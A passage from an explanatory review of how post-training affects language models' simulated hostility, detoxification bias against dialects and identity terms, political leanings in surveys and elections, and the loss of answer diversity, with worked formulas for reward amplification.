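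The researchers also checked whether toxicity appeared within and between the same political coalitions as in the real data. At least 97 percent of the correlations were not statistically significant. For toxicity within coalitions, this means little, because each correlation rests on only four coalitions and must exceed 0.95 to be significant. Toxicity between coalitions is a better test because its twelve pairings lower the threshold to about 0.58, but the simulations rarely reached that level. Three virtual weeks may have been too short for realistic rivalries to develop.

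The Italian and Spanish studies both used models with weakened refusals, and both got unusually mild text. Removing refusals lets a model play an angry commenter, but it may still write the commenter's lines in an assistant's tone.

### Political personas as caricatures

Models can also portray people as more hostile than they are. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek replied to posts that these people had answered. In one condition, the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, and in the other it contained the user's name, biography and 30 tweets.

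With only the score, most models wrote muted replies, though the larger Gemini model wrote many partisan ones. A DeepSeek model playing Republican users wrote recognizably pro-Republican replies about 45 percent of the time, and adding the biography and tweets raised this to 95 percent. The added information also made simulated neutral users partisan, cutting their share of neutral replies from 71 to 13 percent.

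A user could count as partisan in the study with far less than 95 percent. The study classified users as Republican if their pro-Republican tweets outnumbered their pro-Democratic ones by more than a quarter of their total, so someone with 40 percent pro-Republican tweets and 60 percent neutral ones would qualify. With the richer prompt, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models expressed their users' politics more consistently than the users did.

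The models also exaggerated symbols and insults. About 87 percent of the real tweets had no emoji and 96 percent had no hashtag, but nearly half of Mistral's replies contained them. The rainbow emoji was almost 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in people's, and some campaign hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common. About 5 percent of people's replies were toxic by the study's measure. Every model stayed below that rate when given only a political score, but Google's models exceeded it when given the person's biography and tweets. Many of their replies scored as more toxic than any of the 30 tweets they were supposed to imitate. The models caricatured users on both sides, but they caricatured right-leaning users more.

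### How muting and caricature coexist

These results are consistent if the amount of detail in the prompt determines which error appears. The model uses the assistant's usual tone when the prompt contains little about the speaker, but when given a vivid identity, it displays that identity's most noticeable features in every reply. InstructGPT's toxicity also depended on the instructions in the prompt.

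Real users vary more than either muted simulations, which leave out hostile posts, or caricatures, which leave out civil ones. The same person may call a senator a crook in one post and thank a stranger for a link in the next.

The two errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose 100 forum users write ten posts each, and ten of them are hostile in half of their posts. That makes 50 hostile posts, or 5 percent of the total. If a simulation makes five of these ten users never hostile and the other five hostile in every post, it also produces 50 hostile posts. The overall rate is correct, but none of the ten behaves like the person being simulated. To find this error, a researcher has to compare how hostility varies within each user's posts as well as across the forum.

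Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to next-token training, which they say gives extra weight to slogans because slogans help predict the surrounding words. This explanation seems incomplete, because next-token loss is lowest when a model uses slogans as often as people do. Post-training may have taught the models to make their use of the supplied profile obvious. The prompt may also have encouraged exaggeration by including the instruction to reply "according to your profile" and presenting the tweets as a demonstration of personality. Running the same prompts on base models would help distinguish these causes, but the study didn't test any base models.

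### Whose ordinary speech counts as toxic

Efforts to remove hostile speech can also remove the ordinary speech of some groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues documented this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). At the time, *detoxification* usually meant filtering a model's training data or steering its output with a toxicity classifier. The researchers applied four such methods to GPT-2 and measured its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

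Steering GPT-2 away from toxicity multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The model gave a typical token in the tweets mentioning minority identities less than a quarter of its former probability. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With another detoxification method at its strongest setting, it was nearly 400 times as high. Raters also found that detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

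This happens because of the examples used to train the toxicity classifier. Annotators who don't know the dialect often label it as offensive. Many genuinely toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in abusive text. The classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and the language model learns to avoid them.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found the same problem when they filtered the training data. Their strictest filter kept only 22 percent of C4's documents. Training on those documents increased the model's loss more on African American English than on white-aligned English, and more on text about female actors than about male actors. When strongly detoxified models produced outputs with high toxicity scores, human raters judged most of those outputs harmless.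 About 30 percent of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further could therefore remove more speech about gay people without making the model less abusive.

A small change in loss can hide a large loss of speech. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, Welbl and colleagues show that the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

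−(ln ε) / n

Suppose a filter removes nine in ten texts about female actors and keeps all texts on other subjects. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 2.3/100, or 0.023 per token, which is easy to overlook. A test based on the probability of real sentences may therefore miss the removal, so researchers also need to count how often such texts appear in the model's output.

Later evidence suggests that the bias persists in current methods, though less uniformly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers machine-translated into African American English. The models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and all 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream English versions. But on pairs written by people, six models significantly favored mainstream English and nine favored African American English.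 Unnatural wording in the machine translations may therefore explain part of the first result.

Filters and moderation systems show similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen prompts and answers). In a sample of web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept about 90 percent of the flagged sentences they read. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the systems' usual error rate.

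*Reclaimed slurs*, which members of a group use among themselves, are especially difficult to classify because their meaning depends on the speaker. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators considered 15.5 percent of posts containing such words harmful if a member of the group had written them, and 82.4 percent if an outsider had. The models overwhelmingly flagged even the reclaimed uses as harmful. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that drag slang such as "throw shade" also receives high toxicity scores, including from a classifier that developers used to filter pretraining data.

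Explaining the difference between reclaimed and hateful uses of a slur doesn't reliably help a model tell them apart. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None agreed reliably with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

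The comparisons of real and generated posts also rely on classifiers, so this bias complicates them. A simulation that leaves out African American English may score as less toxic than one that reproduces the dialect accurately, even if it contains as many insults.

### What harassment and moderation research loses

Suppose a platform tests a hate speech detector on generated replies before using it on real ones. Mistral 24B's original replies would provide only six flagged examples, far too few to estimate how much hate speech the detector misses. The test would also produce almost no false alarms, whereas the detector in the Spanish study would produce about 500 on the same number of harmless human replies. The platform would therefore underestimate how many users it would wrongly punish.

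The benefits of moderation would be hard to see as well. A rule that removes half of all hateful replies would remove about 1,180 from a real set of this size and three from the simulated one. Adding real hateful posts to the simulation would fix only part of this problem, because hostile posts provoke more hostility. If each one provokes R others on average, and R is below 1, then N initial posts lead to a total of

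N / (1 − R)

If each hostile post provokes an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), 100 initial hostile posts lead to a total of 200. If calm simulated users lower R to 0.1, the total is only about 111. Removing 50 of the initial posts would prevent 100 hostile posts in the first case and about 56 in the second. The simulation would therefore underestimate how much hostility early moderation prevents, even though it started with the right amount of abuse.

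In studies of harassment, victims' responses matter as much as the insults. Victims may leave, stop posting or retaliate. If simulated victims answer threats with patient explanations, the forum will seem more resilient than it is. Some kinds of harassment may also be missing. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a simulated forum could contain plenty of rudeness but no racism.

A lack of hostility in simulated users can also change which platform design looks best. Composta and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a feed that promoted posts popular with political opponents led to less toxic conversations. Agents that drift toward neutrality could make contact between opponents seem safer than it would be with real users, while caricatured agents could make the same feed look dangerous because they would campaign in every exchange.

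These errors matter less when hostility barely affects the outcome, as in a study of which news topics attract replies. A comparison between two designs can also remain valid if the missing hostility would have added equal harm to both. Tests of moderation seldom meet that condition, because the amount of hostility determines how much there is to moderate.

Many of moderation classifiers' false alarms involve dialect, identity terms and reclaimed slurs. If the generated users in a fairness test never write that way, a biased moderation system could pass and then wrongly remove real people's posts once it is in use.

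## What happens to political opinions

A model can stop insulting people without changing the political opinions it expresses, so those opinions need separate tests. The most direct tests compare a base model's answers with its tuned version's answers to the same questions. On American surveys, tuning has moved models' answers to the left and made them more consistent. When tuned models can write freely, however, they often describe both sides without choosing one. Researchers have therefore described similar models as liberal or neutral, depending on the task.

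### Matched pairs on an American survey

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported an early version of this result in 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and found that some models tuned with human feedback leaned left. The models also reflected the opinions of some groups poorly, including widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

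Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The questions covered subjects such as abortion, gun control and healthcare. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

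They placed the answers on a single scale using *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents. Among American voters, this score mainly separates Democrats (negative) from Republicans (positive). It explains 32 percent of the variation in the 2022 answers, so two voters with the same score can still disagree about a lot.

| Model family | Leftward shift after tuning, 2022 questions | Leftward shift after tuning, 2024 questions |
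|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

People who called themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on the 2022 questions, and strong Republicans about +4.2. The base models mostly scored within about a point of people who identified with neither party. The exception was Llama's base version, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. The tuned versions scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions, when strong Democrats averaged −2.53.

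### From mixed answers to consistent ones

Tuning also changed how well the answers fitted together. Aldahoul and colleagues counted each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. If p is the share of conservative answers, the variance is

4p(1 − p)

The variance of a set of answers is 1 when they split evenly between the two sides and 0 when they all fall on the same side. The median voter had a variance of about 0.79, which corresponds to a split of 73 to 27 percent. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or a split of about 81 to 19. The three base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while their tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

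A base model scores near the center because it takes the liberal side on some questions and the conservative side on others, and the two roughly cancel out, not because it consistently gives centrist answers. Many real voters who look moderate on average may also mix positions in this way, although political scientists disagree about how many. On this measure, the base models resemble the electorate more closely than their tuned versions do.

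The resemblance could still be superficial. A model that answered by flipping a coin would also score near the center with a variance close to 1. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base models' most common answers stayed the same more than 85 percent of the time when the order of the options changed, which makes pure guessing unlikely. But they had to leave out a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. A model that supported every proposal in the survey would also look like a moderate with mixed opinions if about half of the proposals were conservative.

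A model might give stable answers but combine them in ways few people do. Voters who support both gun control and tighter immigration rules are easy to find, but other pairs of opinions are rare, and the variance doesn't distinguish common pairs from rare ones. The test also keeps only a model's most common answer, so support on six of ten attempts counts the same as support on all ten. As a result, it can't show whether a model reproduces the public's split on any single question.

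The study doesn't show which stage of post-training caused the shift, because it compares models only before and after the whole process. It also covers only three pairs of models, although all three moved in the same direction on both surveys.

The results for tuned models held up when the researchers changed the prompt. They had asked a larger group of models to pretend to be a US voter, then repeated the questions without that instruction. Among the 33 models that took a position often enough to compare, the two sets of answers had an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording the instruction to pretend produced about the same figure. Several models refused to take positions when asked to answer "as an LLM", but those that still answered most questions gave broadly similar answers.

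Giving the models a different role had a larger effect. They all scored on the Democratic side of the main partisan scale when they answered as voters, but their scores spread across the gap between the two parties when they voted on bills as members of Congress. Their positions also varied by issue, which the average doesn't show. About half of their positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, especially on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the strong partisans of the two parties, and Mistral Large was strongly conservative on policing.

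### How a forced choice hides balance

Most of these questions allow only two answers, so a model that would otherwise give a balanced summary has to pick one, and its choice is counted as its ideology. Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that earlier reports of a left-leaning bias may be due in large part to this format.

A tuned model can plausibly be balanced in nearly everything it writes and still take the same side in nearly every survey answer. Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 times to write about a cap on rents. It describes both sides in 980 answers, supports the cap in 18 and opposes it in 2. Most readers would call this model neutral. If a survey rules out the balanced answer and the other answers keep their proportions, the model supports the cap in 18 of every 20 answers, or 90 percent of the time. An instruction to choose a side may also change the proportions, so nobody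 can calculate one result from the other.

Paul Röttger and colleagues built *IssueBench* to measure what models write in more ordinary use. It combines 212 political issues with about 3,900 writing tasks drawn from real users' requests. Biases on particular issues were common and persistent in the ten models they tested, so models don't always write balanced text when given open-ended tasks.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, including speeches, letters and policy briefs. Each prompt had three versions, presenting the proposal neutrally, as a good idea or as a bad one. Six tuned models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish, and another model classified each text as supportive, opposed or balanced.

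With the neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided supporting texts on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. On average, the models argued for a proposal 83 to 93 percent of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it 97 to 99 percent of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea.

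The supportive texts seem to reflect the wording of the prompts as well as the models' politics. One of the neutral prompts asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and it would be odd to answer with an essay against the euro. On a scale from −2 (opposition) to +2 (support), the five models other than Grok also averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Those proposals point in opposite political directions, so the models may simply have supported whichever proposal they were given.

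Grok's answers had a clearer political direction. It scored −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal, both conservative positions. It was also more supportive than the others of immediate deportation for minor offenses and of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

In the Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the study's researchers say the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, although Grok was almost equally close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences in a model's distance from the parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

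A position in the middle may be weaker evidence of a model's political leanings than it seems. Each party had a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, and a model's distance from a party was the average gap between their positions. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, which is 1 away from any mild party position and 2 away from any strong one, whether left or right. It would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest positions, even if it had never favored that party's policies. The classifier's judgments also need checking, since two people had not yet reviewed a planned sample of 540 texts.

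The political leaning a model shows in a forced choice also depends on the subject and language of the question. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models from 27 families leaned center-left on abstract political questionnaires, but not in concrete decisions on Swiss referendums. Grok and Mistral voted no in 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, whichever side proposed them. Mistral's approval rate was 17 percent in German and 82 percent in Romansh, one of Switzerland's smaller national languages. Calling any of these models left-wing or right-wing without naming the test therefore omits most of what determined the result.

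### Forced choices in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, TechCrunch reported on a study in which the research group Convovo told language models to pick candidates in the American midterm elections. Grok chose Republicans 92 percent of the time, and OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97 percent. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, examined Convovo's published data and found the numbers behind those percentages.

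Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races, three times per race. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both models could search the web.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Any other answer | 13 | 24 |

The headline percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. GPT named a Democrat in 75 percent of all its responses, and Grok named a Republican in 66 percent. Each model still heavily favored one party, but refused to answer more than a fifth of the time despite being instructed not to refuse. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not represent the experience of using ChatGPT.

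A model that always chose the Democrat would give nearly the same answers as GPT, whatever it had learned about the candidates, so the answers for the 479 races shouldn't be read as 479 separate opinions. The question also gave no information about the voter. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, APARC, describes a test during Japan's February 2026 election in which five models received profiles of voters and recommended a party for each. Changing a voter's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. A model may therefore default to one party when it has no information about the user and still follow the user's views when it is given them.

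It is unclear how much of Convovo's result comes from post-training. Each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read, and these may have included instructions from xAI. Search may also have affected the result. In a follow-up without search, in which the prompt listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. The follow-up changed both the search setting and the information in the prompt, so it doesn't show which change caused the refusals.

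The pages a model finds could affect which candidate it picks. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content partnerships with the company. But Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources five models used for questions about Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. They point out that training ends well before polling day, so a model has to get current information from the web. Its training could still influence what it searches for and which pages it relies on.

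### Answers that depend on the user

People don't normally use a model the way Convovo's test does. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and use them in its answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, examined how this memory affects the political information it gives.

In the last days before the midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races let the researchers use their ChatGPT accounts to send questions. Each account received every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side). Their input did not show which answers had used memory.

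ChatGPT's answers vary even under identical settings. To account for this, the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average gap between two answers under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

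The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The answers' tone and sources barely changed, so most of the slant seemed to come from what they emphasized.

The average effect is small, but some individual answers differed by much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Comparing answers within the same account reduces the influence of any political lean in the judges, since a judge that always rated answers too far left would do so whether memory was on or off.

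Earlier research found similar effects when users stated their identity directly. Fortune (2025) described an MIT study of the 2024 election in which remarks such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed models' answers to varying degrees. A test that sends a model each question without any history measures its default answers, which many users may never see in exactly that form.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether discussing a policy with a model changed voters' attitudes. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, it shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. They found no persuasive effect without such instructions, even though the same models had given partisan survey answers.

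### Partisan information inside a tuned model

The survey answers suggest that tuned models have a political lean, which often doesn't show in their open-ended writing. Tam looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Meta tuned it with supervised fine-tuning, selection among the model's own answers, and *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

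Tam gave the base and tuned versions the same 84 sentence openings about politics, history, science and everyday subjects. These two pairs are typical of the political ones.

| Opening | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Abortion access in America should be" | "a right, not a privilege", followed by complaints about the lack of providers | Calls the topic complex and sensitive, then begins to list arguments for and against |
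| "Medicare for All would" | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes a proposed reform that would provide universal healthcare coverage |

The base model sounds like a progressive in the first row and a conservative in the second. This fits the mixed survey answers of the larger Llama base model, although the two studies used different questions. Both versions gave ordinary kitchen advice when the opening was about cooking steak.

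To measure what happened before the words appeared, Tam used the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent a text as it passes through the model's layers. She had trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the tuned model's hidden states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe learned a direction ω that separates the parties, which gives any hidden state h a score:

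s = h · ω

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Positive scores are typical of Republican tweets and negative ones of Democratic tweets. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican one higher about 93 percent of the time.

Scores for the 84 openings ranged from −0.500 to 1.253 in the base model and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the tuned model, so the span fell from 1.753 to about 0.4. The standard deviation, which is a better guide because it depends on all the openings and not just the two most extreme, fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

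The tuned model still has the information that distinguishes the parties, since the probe could separate their tweets using the model's hidden states. Tam argues that post-training disconnects this information from the text the model writes. She used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks hidden states into simpler components called features, and found five features that responded to recognizable partisan arguments. One responded to attacks on Joe Biden. On the 84 openings, these features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the tuned model.

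She then artificially strengthened two of these features in both versions. The base model's text about federal diversity programs became dismissive or enthusiastic, depending on the feature, while the tuned model still described the programs neutrally.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Tam notes that partisan scores shifted by the same amount in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the tuned model's representation still responds. But adding a fixed list of numbers v to a hidden state always changes the score by v · ω, since

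(h + v) · ω = h · ω + v · ω

This would be true even of a model that had kept no partisan structure. The probe's accuracy on the tweets and the difference in the text are better evidence.

The probe was also trained on the tuned model, so the base model's scores show how much its hidden states vary along that direction but don't reliably show whether they are left-wing or right-wing. A probe trained on the base model might give a different comparison. Formatting could also explain some of the narrowing. Tuned models usually receive requests between standard markers, and if Tam's did, the identical text around each opening would make the hidden states more alike.

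The tuned model wrote neutral text but scored 0.169 on average, on the Republican side, so even its scores cannot be read as political opinions. About two thirds of this average came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The largest contribution from a single feature came from one that responded to numbered lists and formal citations. Republicans had written most of the tweets that activated this feature strongly, so using lists, as assistants often do, moved the score slightly toward the Republican side.

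Tam studied one model with 8 billion parameters. Other models may work differently, especially those tuned with reinforcement learning or, like Grok, designed to have a distinctive voice.

The partisan information that a tuned model keeps may also be inaccurate. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked several tuned models where the two American parties stand on issues such as health insurance, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the answers with the positions that Democrats and Republicans chose for themselves. Their equation for exaggeration, applied to Republicans, is

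predicted position = (1 + γ) × Republican average − γ × Democratic average

γ measures how much a model exaggerates a party's position, as a fraction of the gap between the two parties' averages. If Republicans average 5 and Democrats average 3, a model with γ equal to 0 accurately predicts 5 for Republicans, while a model with γ equal to 0.5 predicts 6. The models exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did when making the same predictions. Warning the models about stereotyping reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it. A tuned model asked to speak for Republicans may therefore misrepresent them even if it has no preference between the parties.

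### Where the lean comes from

The question format can't fully explain the results, because the base and tuned models in each matched pair answered the same forced-choice questions, and every tuned model scored further left than its base model. But the format can make a slight preference look like a strong conviction, as in the rent example, so the survey scores are better evidence of which way a model leans than of how strongly it leans in ordinary use.

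Labelers' political views are an obvious possible cause, because post-training rewards the answers labelers prefer, but there is little evidence for this. OpenAI didn't publish the political views of InstructGPT's labelers. The three model families in the matched pairs come from developers in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, so the politics of any one country's labelers are unlikely to explain all three shifts. But developers sometimes train on text from each other's models, so a preference that began with one company's labelers could have spread.

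Developers' choices also matter. Grok models were the most conservative on average in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, which fits xAI's stated aims, but even they scored on the Democratic side when they answered as voters. A few months later, Grok overwhelmingly preferred Republican candidates, but it was answering a different question, with web search and unseen text in the prompt, and the model may also have changed.

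The pretraining text also leans left, at least in the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined. But most base models in the matched pairs were near the center, which suggests that the text alone does not produce the tuned models' lean. The text could still contribute indirectly, by supplying the opinions that post-training later brings out.

Rewarding a model for truthfulness might also move its political answers to the left. Suyash Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models trained to prefer true statements to false ones also tended to score left-leaning political statements higher. On climate, some of the political dispute concerns established facts, so training for accuracy could shift answers to the left without any labeler favoring a party. That explanation is less plausible for government spending or welfare, where people can agree on the facts and still want different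 policies. Perhaps true statements and left-leaning ones share a style in the training data, and the reward models learned to recognize it. Bruinsma and colleagues cite this work as one reason a single ideology score is hard to interpret.

The lean may also come from the character of the assistant. A base model imitates many speakers, who would give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, while a tuned model usually answers as one educated, careful assistant who is eager to help. If people who write like that lean left in the training text, the model may also reproduce their opinions. This would explain why tuning makes answers more consistent as well as more liberal, since the same speaker now answers all 46 questions. Researchers could test the idea by giving a base model the survey inside a transcript in which a polite expert answers a stranger's questions. If its answers moved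 toward those of its tuned version, the opinions would seem to come with the role, and changing the labelers' politics might do little to remove them.

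## Why tuned models give less varied answers than people

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers much more lopsided than they would be if post-training removed only abuse, because it changes the probability of every answer according to its reward, including the acceptable ones. Suppose 45 percent of a base model's answers about a rent cap support it, 35 percent oppose it and 20 percent are insults. Removing only the insults would leave 56 percent in favor and 44 percent against, so the ratio of support to opposition would not change.

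### How a small difference in reward grows

Besides the reward and the KL penalty, InstructGPT's objective had a term for predicting GPT-3's original training text. Without that term, the best possible result of training has an exact formula. For a prompt x, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The sums run over all possible answers y. The model in training gives answer y a probability of π(y | x), and r(x, y) is the reward for it. π_ref is the reference model, which for InstructGPT was the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Now define a new distribution:

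π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π*(y | x))

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore largest when π equals π*, so ideal training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

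The table applies this to the rent example, with invented rewards and β = 0.2.

| Answer | Reference share | Reward | exp(r/β) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the cap | 45% | 1.0 | 148 | 78% |
| Opposes the cap | 35% | 0.8 | 55 | 22% |
| Insults someone | 20% | −1.0 | 0.007 | 0.002% |

Training almost eliminates the insults, as intended, but it also cuts opposition to 22 percent, half of what removing the insults alone would have left. The cause is a reward gap of 0.2, which multiplies the odds of support over opposition by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7. Labelers might have produced that gap without any hostility to landlords, for example if the opposing answers they saw were slightly less well written.

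A weaker penalty makes the effect far larger. With these rewards and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, only about one answer in 28,000 would oppose the cap. Real models may not become this extreme, because developers stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and InstructGPT's training included an extra term that pulled the model back toward the text it was first trained on. DPO is derived from the same formula, so it can also magnify small preferences.

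### From a majority to near unanimity

The same formula shows what happens when labelers disagree. A reward model fitted to their choices learns a gap of log(q/(1 − q)) between two answers if a share q of labelers prefers one of them. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by

(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Suppose 60 percent of labelers prefer a supportive answer to an opposing one, and the reference model gives each equally often. With β = 1, the trained model would give the supportive answer 60 percent of the time, matching the labelers. With β = 0.2, it would do so 88 percent of the time. With β = 0.02, the odds of a supportive answer would be 1.5^50 to 1, or more than 600 million to 1. Training can therefore turn a modest majority into near unanimity even when the reward model accurately represents the labelers' disagreement.

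Training on rankings doesn't necessarily favor a compromise answer. Suppose 60 percent of labelers rank a supportive answer first, a two-sided answer second and an opposing answer last, while the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. Labelers then split 60 to 40 on every pair of answers, and the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the reference model gave all three answers equally often, training with β = 0.2 would produce the supportive answer 76 percent of the time, the two-sided answer 19 percent and the opposing answer 5 percent. Every labeler might have considered the two-sided answer almost as good as their favorite, but rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one answer over another. If the labelers had given scores instead, the two-sided answer could have had the highest average.

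### The largest loss came before any reward

In practice, reward maximization may not be the main cause. Ziaei measured how well a model simulated World Values Survey respondents after each stage of its training. The Allen Institute for AI built the model, an assistant called Tulu 3, from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

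The test used 10,000 answers to six questions in twelve countries. For each respondent, the prompt gave a profile of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in other people and how traditional the person's values were. The model replied with a number on the question's scale. In the table, a dispersion retention of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as the human answers.

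| Stage | Dispersion retention | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Respondents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed half of the spread, and the later stages barely changed it. The formula above can't explain this drop because supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards or rankings. It still trains the model to match the proportions in its training text, but that text now consists of example assistant answers. If most of them sound like the same careful, educated speaker, a model can match their proportions perfectly and still lose the variety found in web text.

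The base model was not a good standard either, because its answers varied too much. It matched fewer respondents than always choosing each question's most common answer would have, and its average error was larger than that of the tuned versions. Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling caused none of the extra variation. The base model's answers must have changed with differences between the profiles in ways that real respondents' answers did not. Tuning may therefore have removed some noise along with real differences of opinion.

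The base model still had the lowest Wasserstein distance of the eleven models not trained on the survey. Its distance was 0.52, compared with about 0.7 for the three tuned versions, though the margins of error overlap. Prompt format may account for part of the difference, since the base model received a profile and question to complete, while the tuned models received instructions in a chat.

The gap between Western and other countries also appeared at the supervised stage. Ziaei suggests that the pretraining data may underrepresent the other countries, but did not measure this. Underrepresentation alone would not explain why the base model lacked the gap.

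### Training on the survey itself
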